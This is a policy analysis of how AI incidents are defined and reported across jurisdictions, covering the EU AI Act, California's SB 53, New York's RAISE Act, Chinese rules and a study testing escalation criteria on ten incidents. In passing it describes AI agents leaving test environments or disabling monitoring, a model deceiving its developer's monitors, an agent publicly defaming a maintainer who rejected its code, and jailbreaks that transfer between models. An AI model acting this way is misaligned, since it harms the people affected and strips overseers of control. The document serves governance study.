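# Learning from AI incidents across borders under different national reporting rules

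## What incident reports are for and why AI failures repeat across countries

AI incident reporting means telling an authority, or another body that collects such reports, about an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, were making sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The research group AI Forensics put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour (cited in Gomez, Harré and colleagues, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). Although one product made all the images, authorities responded separately, each under its own law and looking mainly at harm in its own territory. According to the Reuters round-up in The Herald, *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), India's IT ministry demanded a report within 72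 hours, Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images, Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and the European Commission and two British regulators each opened an investigation. Australia's online safety regulator concluded that the child-related examples it had reviewed fell below the Australian legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, while Britain's privacy regulator gave reported images of children as one of its reasons for investigating.

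xAI's remedy followed the same borders. On 14 January the company announced a block on making pictures of scantily dressed people. It applied only to users in places where the law forbids such pictures, and xAI did not say which places those were. The model presumably kept the ability. A person living under a strict law could still appear in a picture that somebody made in a country without one.

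### Why one flaw surfaces in several places

Most of the strongest general-purpose models come from the United States and China, and people everywhere use them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of places that host no frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. It gives an example close to the Grok case. A developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children, but the material can appear wherever people use the model. Applications that other companies build on the model may have the same weakness.

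Changing supplier may not prevent a failure from recurring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that models from different developers often share vulnerabilities. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, frequently works on many other models too. Developers also test in similar ways. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI security evaluation let the company's models into another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This shows that an account of one company's failure can be useful to another. But the account spread because of publicity, and a reporting system also has to work for failures that the press doesn't cover.

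Nobody knows how many such failures there are. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers maintain, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Schwab and colleagues cite these figures as a sign that incidents are rising, not as a complete count. Some of the rise could come from wider use of AI or closer press attention.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

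An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The wording follows the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health, psychological harm included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
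- harm to property, communities or the environment

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is broader and includes any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the OECD classifies near misses as hazards.

Other sources define incidents differently from the OECD. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" only for a condition of the system, such as a flaw that has not yet been triggered. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find the same split across the field, with most policy definitions based on harm that has happened and several databases also including harm that nearly happened. US federal agencies have added a category that does not depend on harm. (Their documents now use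 "super intelligence", or SI, where most others use AI.) In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a "control incident" is one in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. If an agent leaves its test environment but damages nothing, the OECD would call it a hazard, Wei and Heim an incident, and the US agencies a control incident, so counts based on the three definitions cannot be meaningfully added together.

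An incident report is an account of an event that someone sends to an authority or other receiving body, whether or not a law requires it. A notification is a short, fast message from one government telling another that something has happened. Statutes often use "notify" for a company's message to its regulator, but here that message counts as an incident report.

### Three purposes that pull apart

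Wei and Heim distinguish two goals for a reporting system: safety learning, so that people can prevent further failures, and accountability for whoever caused a failure. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper for the British government, adds a third goal, coordinating responses to major incidents where speed is critical. A single report seldom serves all three goals well.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model under test sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. For emergency purposes, the police needed only a same-day message telling them to disregard the tip. Another developer running similar tests would want a longer, later report explaining why two months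 passed before anyone noticed and which monitor should have caught it. A plaintiff's lawyer would turn to that same explanation first. Hoefer argues that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which helps a prosecutor as much as it helps the next engineer. A company that expects both to read its report therefore has reason to disclose less.

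Wei and Heim reach the same conclusion from older industries, where they find that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare. People may stop reporting to a voluntary system if it sends their reports straight to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, one for learning and another through which citizens' reports can lead to regulatory audits. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that governments pilot safe harbours, which give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.

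The objection to a safe harbour is that a negligent company could protect itself by confessing. If the protection covers only the report, and investigators can still obtain the logs and question the staff, it weakens accountability only a little. But with AI, the report could plausibly be the only evidence an authority ever sees, and protecting it would then weaken accountability a great deal.

### The steps between a failure and a lesson abroad

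For a failure in one country to change what people do in another, roughly eight things have to happen.

1. Somebody detects the event. Automated monitoring leaves gaps: in one study of generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people and not monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.
2. Whoever detected it decides to report. Each reporting law has a trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable, and outside it the choice is the company's. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.
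3. The report reaches a body able to use it. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, reporting duties run through channels borrowed from other regimes, and four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI.
4. Somebody finds the cause, which requires evidence that still exists and an investigator with access to it.
5. Somebody describes the case in terms that allow comparison. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, and according to Sidhu and colleagues nobody has applied any of them to the full collection.
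6. The information crosses a border.
7. Somebody pools it with similar cases. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, both assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to aggregate related IT incidents that share a root cause.
8. A developer, a user or a regulator elsewhere changes something.

If any step breaks down, the learning stops, at least through official channels. Early breakdowns do the most damage because they leave the later steps with nothing to work on. Gomez and colleagues saw this when they tested ten AI incidents against criteria for deciding which cases need an international response. The criteria depended on definitions, which in turn depended on data. A threshold will never be triggered if nobody holds the data it relies on, however carefully a legislature words it.

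Lessons sometimes spread even when a step in the reporting process fails. GovAI notes that the public learned of the 2026 agent breaches through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Learning this way depends on someone choosing to publish.

The cross-border step looks especially weak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a project co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in six countries, and for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises in seven. The sample is small, and public information would not reveal a confidential channel between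 two governments, so the true position may be somewhat better.

### What makes AI harder than older products

When an AI model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can change it overnight, for every user or only for some, whereas a car with faulty brakes still has them when the investigator arrives. By mid-January xAI had changed the availability of Grok's image tools at least twice, first limiting them to paying subscribers and then also restricting them by location. A good fix can reach every country the same day, but a regulator abroad who tries to reproduce a failure may be testing a different product unless the developer kept the old version and its settings. For this reason, GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve.

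Causes are often hard to establish even when the evidence is available. The usual test asks whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. Gomez and colleagues found that a single conversation can't answer this for psychological harm. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. It is unknown how many of them would have shown these risk factors anyway. A pattern may be visible only across many cases, so any one authority with only a handful may miss it, which is an argument for pooling cases.

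The records of a single incident can be split across several countries. Suppose a bank in Kenya builds a loan adviser on an American company's model, and the adviser misleads a customer in Uganda. The developer has most of the technical logs, the bank knows what instructions it gave the model, and the customer knows about the lost money. Authorities in the three countries could each hold one piece. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer may see its model give dangerous help and never learn what happened next. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no logs at all. Responsibilities are unsettled even within the United States, where a federal workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities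 of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work, along with evidence collection and information sharing.

### The main bodies

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and receives serious incident reports from the developers of the most powerful ones. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state, receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that SB 53 requires from frontier developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST, works on voluntary standards and guidance. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists it under what seems to be a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.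 The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was the lead issuer of its 2023 rules on generative AI. As Wei and Heim describe them, these rules require providers to give users a way to report problems and to report illegal content to the government themselves. The OECD publishes shared definitions and a common reporting framework and runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI incidents, but it cannot require companies to report anything.

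## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A developer that detects a failure has to work out which of these bodies, if any, it must tell. Each law has its own trigger for reporting, and triggers differ in which harms count, how much harm is required and whose systems are covered. Many countries have no trigger. Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting that Schwab and colleagues made for their twenty middle-power jurisdictions, 78 note the absence of any provision. The other 27 cover provisions that either require reporting or only recommend it. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions across all the topics in the study, but only two on incident reporting.

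### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote the list, which in substance is:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
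- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but is stricter, since most of the harms must be serious and damage to infrastructure must also be irreversible. Rights violations don't have to be serious, so a minor breach of data protection law could count even though a minor injury would not.

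Article 73 of the Act requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose intended purpose poses a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A separate reporting duty covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company whose product falls into neither group does not have to report an incident under the Act, even a fatal one.

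The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how model developers can comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's four harms, according to Gomez and colleagues. These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's outputs. A signatory should report a breach if it knows, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model helped cause it. Signatories should therefore report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt, while a developer that has not signed can argue that it need not report the theft unless it leads to one of the Act's four harms.

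### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of event. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
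- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" has a demanding definition of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

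- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law encourages but does not require reports about models below that threshold.

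The statute applies the figure of 50 people to the risk and does not expressly repeat it for the harm. Suppose a model carries out an attack that could have killed hundreds but injures three. A lawyer could argue that this is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or that the risk materialises only when the toll passes 50, and the text does not settle which reading is correct.

Secondary accounts of the law also differ. Gomez and colleagues write that stolen weights count if the theft leads to death, bodily injury "or property damage", but they cite section 1107 of the Labor Code, which is part of the act's rules for employees who report concerns. The definition that governs developers' reports, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, mentions only death or bodily injury. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the theft of the model would not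 meet that trigger. The incident might still count as harm from a materialised catastrophic risk if, for example, the model had emptied the accounts without meaningful human oversight and the risk was of losses above $1 billion. Here again, it is unsettled whether the actual losses would also have to exceed that figure.

The amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four events and the same definition of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate). According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), and the codified act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026).

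The two states differ mainly on when the duty to report begins and whom it covers. New York's reporting period can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that avoids confirming its suspicions therefore gains less time in New York. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

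From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review does not cover the four reportable events, the part of the law most likely to look wrong once real cases arrive.

### China's graded cybersecurity incidents

In China, the most detailed thresholds come from general cybersecurity rules. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sort incidents into four levels: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. Network operators must report any incident that is relatively major or above. An incident is relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than one million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). It is major if it exposes the data of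 more than ten million people, and particularly major if it exposes the data of more than 100 million.

These rules cover damage to networks, information systems and data, whatever the cause. They include AI failures that do such damage, but probably not a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm. The thresholds are based on how many people an incident affects, so an incident can be reportable even if it harms each person only slightly.

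### Five events under each trigger

The table applies these triggers to five invented events. It assumes that each event involves a frontier model, that the developer has signed the EU Code, and that the event falls within every law's jurisdiction.

| Event | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | China's cybersecurity grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital tool suggests a lethal dose; a nurse notices and the patient is unharmed | No | No | No | No |
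| Thieves copy a model's weights; no known injury | Probably not | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No | Possibly, depending on how officials grade the stolen data |
| One fault makes a chatbot reveal the home addresses of 1.2 million people | Probably, as a breach of data protection law | Probably, for the same reason | No | Yes, relatively major |
| A chatbot's medical advice leads to one user's death | Yes | Yes | No, unless the death came from loss of control | Probably not |
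| A model in ordinary internal use deceives its developer's monitors; no harm follows | No | No, unless a breach follows | Yes, if it demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |

The near miss is not reportable in any jurisdiction, and none of the other events is reportable in all of them. No event is reportable in both the EU and US columns. The European Commission's AI Office would receive reports of the stolen weights, the exposed addresses and the death, while California would receive only the report of the deceptive model. Anyone who compared the two sets of reports without knowing what triggers a report in each place might conclude that models fail in different ways in the EU and the US.

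The causal tests differ as well. The EU definition accepts indirect causes, and the Code asks for a report on a death even when the model's link to it is only suspected. For catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires the model to have contributed materially to the harm, including when it was combined with other software. Gomez and colleagues see a difficulty here for AI that companies embed in larger systems, where the model may be one of several components that caused the harm.

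### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues set out to learn whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they are supposed to catch. Two texts from the study circulate as versions of one preprint. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* is the longer and explains the criteria, while *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* is a workshop paper that concentrates on the tests. The team built its own framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response, drawing on the EU AI Act, SB 53 and rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor takes each incident through eight criteria in order:

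1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does the applicable law exclude the field, as it may for military systems?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Has a model given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model without confirmed containment, or has a developer lost the confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system? Any of these is enough, even without confirmed harm.
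4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up the harm across the group. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar deployments and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
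6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in several countries, or does containing it require action abroad?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others?
8. **Near miss.** Did an averted event that would have been severe reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

The framework classifies an incident as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries or developers should get information or help, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The team tried the framework on ten incidents.

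| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage (2025) | Escalate |
| Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent (2026) | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at OpenClaw/Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (2026) | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm (2025 onward) | Escalate |
| An OpenClaw agent publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code (2026) | Alert |
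| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI is unknown (2025) | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets with little human review (2024) | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert authorities to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada (2026) | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns in several countries (2024–2026) | Escalate |
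| Pro-Kremlin sites published articles intended to enter AI training data (2024 onward) | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on severe, self-contained events with a traceable cause, such as the cyber-espionage. The near-miss criterion helps with events like the exposed database, which a framework based only on harm would have missed. Researchers at the security firm Wiz got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Because they disclosed the flaw responsibly, the actual harm scored only 2 to 3.

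The study is inconsistent about why the Grok and psychological-harm cases were escalated. In one place it says the severity test escalated both, after the pattern criterion had combined many small harms. But it also reports that neither case got past level 3 in any category, because the scale has no adequate descriptors for distress, dependence or loss of dignity. The longer text then attributes both escalations to cross-border spread and calls the severity test essentially non-functional for this kind of harm. If so, combining the harms made little difference in the two cases that most needed it. The scale also gives no extra weight to vulnerable victims, so the score did not change even though AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the Grok material it recovered depicted minors.

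### Why triggers miss incidents

From the tests and a reading of the two laws, the workshop paper derives four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

If a rule requires confirmed harm, a developer that discovers someone has copied its model's weights may never report the theft, because it may not hear of an injury that follows in another country. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which governments must notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza.

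Both laws treat each incident separately, whereas the EU's financial rules add related incidents together over a rolling six-month period. Developers following the EU Code should describe related patterns, but only in a report on a serious incident that has already happened.

The EU's fundamental-rights category is hard for developers to apply, because they would have to list every relevant duty, decide what would breach it and find a sign of that breach in their own data. SB 53's figures are clear but very high. The workshop paper gives the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below both thresholds. The EU's financial rules set lower, measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000.

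**Some harms continue without a distinct event to report.** Chatbots, for example, may harm some users' mental health continuously, with no moment at which an incident starts. A trigger based on the presence of harm would then fire permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on harm categories, monitor how often each occurs, and report when the rate rises beyond a set tolerance. Banks already treat fraud losses this way. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), a shorter summary of the project, omits this pattern and lists only the other three, but also calls for baselines for continuing harms.

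Even well-designed triggers can miss incidents if only developers have to apply them. Gomez and Machado report that intelligence services and investigative journalists detected some state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems.

A walkthrough of ten chosen cases can show that a criterion fails in a particular way, since one clear failure is enough, but it cannot give a detection rate. The team selected the cases to cover certain risks and test difficult edge cases. It also wrote and applied the criteria itself, with no independent standard for which incidents deserved escalation. The ten cases are not fully separate, because the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. All ten were already known, so the exercise cannot show what happens to failures that nobody notices.

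The three labels also come from applying the team's framework, so "discard" does not mean that the EU or California would have ignored the case. The claim that existing laws miss some incidents is based mostly on reading their wording. The wording is strong evidence that a gap exists, for example for stolen weights, but weak evidence of how many incidents the laws miss.

### Whether near misses should count

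Gomez and colleagues find that neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report a near miss on its own. SB 53's deception trigger comes closest because it doesn't require an injury, but it covers only one type of behaviour. Under the EU Code, developers report near misses mainly as background to a serious incident. They can leave this background until a four-weekly update or the final report, which is due within 60 days after they resolve the incident. The AI Office might learn of near misses sooner through updates to a developer's safety documents, but the developer decides whether they are important enough to include.

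*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* applies six tests to a country's incident reporting, one of which is whether it covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. EU law already covers some such events in cybersecurity. The NIS2 directive, which sets rules for essential services, covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that have.

One argument for narrow triggers is that a duty to report every close call would weigh most on firms with few compliance staff, and SB 53's findings include the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Such a duty would also bury important reports among trivial ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers' staff already have to check high volumes of automated alerts, and a regulator would have to do the same work with less knowledge of each system. If a model almost helps with a dangerous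 request and a filter stops it, that is arguably a near miss, and a large developer may see many of these every day.

Companies also need to know clearly what they must report if they can be fined for not reporting it. In New York, a large frontier developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Whether an event could have caused harm is a matter of judgement, and an honest engineer and a prosecutor may later disagree about it. Gomez and colleagues accept that their framework leaves the boundary unclear, because a working safeguard or luck may have prevented the harm, or minor harm may have occurred when worse harm was close.

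Supporters of reporting near misses can reply that the most severe harms are rare, and that waiting for them means learning slowly and only after serious damage. The exposed agent database had the same weakness whether researchers or criminals found it first. A company that would suffer from disclosing a near miss also has a conflict of interest when it decides whether the near miss was material.

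Before the Canadian shooting, OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but told no one, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for credible and imminent risk. A lower threshold would also have sent the police reports about other people who wrote violent things but did nothing violent, with some loss of privacy for them, so the right threshold is less obvious than it seems in hindsight. The framework that Gomez and colleagues designed to catch such gaps also excludes this case.

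The objections about burden and certainty apply mainly to rules with open-ended wording. A developer can usually find out whether someone copied its model weights or an agent disabled its monitoring, even when it cannot tell whether the event could have caused serious harm. A short list of such events, like the one in the smallpox rule, would probably add few reports and little legal doubt. The list would leave out kinds of near miss that nobody thought to include, and for those a voluntary channel seems more workable than a duty backed by fines.

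### Military and national security systems

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service for military, defence or national security purposes, but it covers a dual-use system once someone deploys it for another purpose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a narrower exception that removes the federal government's lawful activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. As worded, this exception affects only the two triggers that refer to catastrophic risk, not the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control. If a developer lost control of a frontier model during a lawful military operation and someone died, the developer would apparently still have to report it to California, though federal secrecy rules could well prevent this.

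Exclusions can leave severe incidents unreported, as the military case in the Gomez study shows. Israel's armed forces reportedly used the Lavender and Gospel systems across 37,000 targets with minimal human review, and critics allege mass civilian casualties. The team estimated the severity at level 5, the highest in the set, but discarded the case at the scope criterion. The two texts also conflict here. In the longer one, the framework has no excluded fields, yet the case is discarded under a military exclusion. In the workshop paper, the framework defers to exclusions in existing law. The team raises the possibility of a "refer out" route, which would at least send severe military cases to another body and leave a record.

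Public incident databases accept incidents from any field, but they rely on press reports and cannot compel a ministry to explain what went wrong. Military failures matter to civilian users because the same general-purpose model can run in a targeting system and in a hospital. If it misreads a certain kind of image, the flaw may show up first in military use, and no civilian regulator would hear of it. Governments have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a full account of how a weapon fails would help an enemy. A brief technical warning about the model, without details of the operation, would reveal much less, but the civilian reporting laws do not provide for one.

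## Filing the report in the United States, the European Union and China

Once an event triggers a reporting duty, the developer has to send the report to the right recipient by the deadline. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California passed a reporting law that September, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The shortest Chinese deadline is one hour, while California normally allows 15 days.

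### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but businesses that build products on their models don't have to. The California State Assembly analysis describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, which would often be much tighter than the limit in the enacted text.

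If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The statute names no single recipient. If the danger is in another country, the appropriate authority could plausibly be a foreign one, which would make this one of the few provisions in any AI law under which a warning goes directly to where people need it. It is unclear whether the urgent message replaces the 15-day report, so a cautious developer would send both.

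The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to, and the law sets no date for a final one. California could therefore be left with one paragraph written before anyone knew the cause. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the Office is only required to review reports from developers.

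Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under that section. Few companies with so little revenue can afford to train a model above the law's threshold. The most likely exception is a new laboratory with wealthy investors and very few customers.

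New York allows less time. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a reporting channel open to both developers and the public, where reports must include the same four items as in California. A developer could send nearly the same text to both states but would have to finish it for New York first, so New York's deadline will in practice govern most reports about models used in both.

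The New York attorney general can enforce the duty, but the Act gives private individuals no right to sue, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. Someone harmed in an incident that a developer concealed would need another legal basis to sue.

### Federal law and preemption

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI developers in general to report incidents. Federal agencies collect reports about particular products, including vehicles and medical devices. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty depends on detailed regulations. The duty would apply to an AI failure only if the failure was also a cyber incident at a company covered by the rules.

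New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power. If either office approves a federal rule, a developer could satisfy that state by complying with the federal rule.

The federal government could also preempt, or override, the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group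 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order doesn't repeal a state statute, but an agency might be able to override one if Congress has given it that power, which courts would have to decide.

Congress could settle the matter with a law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

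If a federal reporting duty replaced the state laws, foreign governments would have one American counterpart instead of a growing number of state offices. Preempting the state laws without creating such a duty would end the only general AI incident reporting that American law now requires.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets different reporting recipients and deadlines for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) and high-risk systems (Article 73), but only Article 55 has much practical effect now.

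Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). This extra time matters less than it might in another industry, because developers replace their main models often.

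The Act doesn't define undue delay. For companies that have signed it, the Code of Practice supplies deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties

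The company can leave gaps in its first report and fill them in its four-weekly updates and final report. A provider that hasn't signed the Code still has to satisfy Article 55. If it took three weeks to report a death, it would have trouble arguing that the delay was not undue when its competitors had promised to report within ten days.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Article 101 to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026) thinks this wording helps explain why a company might report an event that doesn't clearly meet the legal definition. The wording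 removes one reason not to file, but it gives no immunity if the report reveals that the company broke the Act.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

*Article 73*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

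These periods can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital waits a week before telling its software supplier, the supplier may have a week less to report.

If the first report is incomplete, the provider follows up with a complete one. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule addresses the problem that developers can change a model overnight.

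The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, even if it has taken no action. Reports from 27 countries would so reach one body. But Article 73 applies to fewer incidents where other EU law already requires equivalent reports. For AI in medical devices, for example, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and a death would be reported under the device rules.

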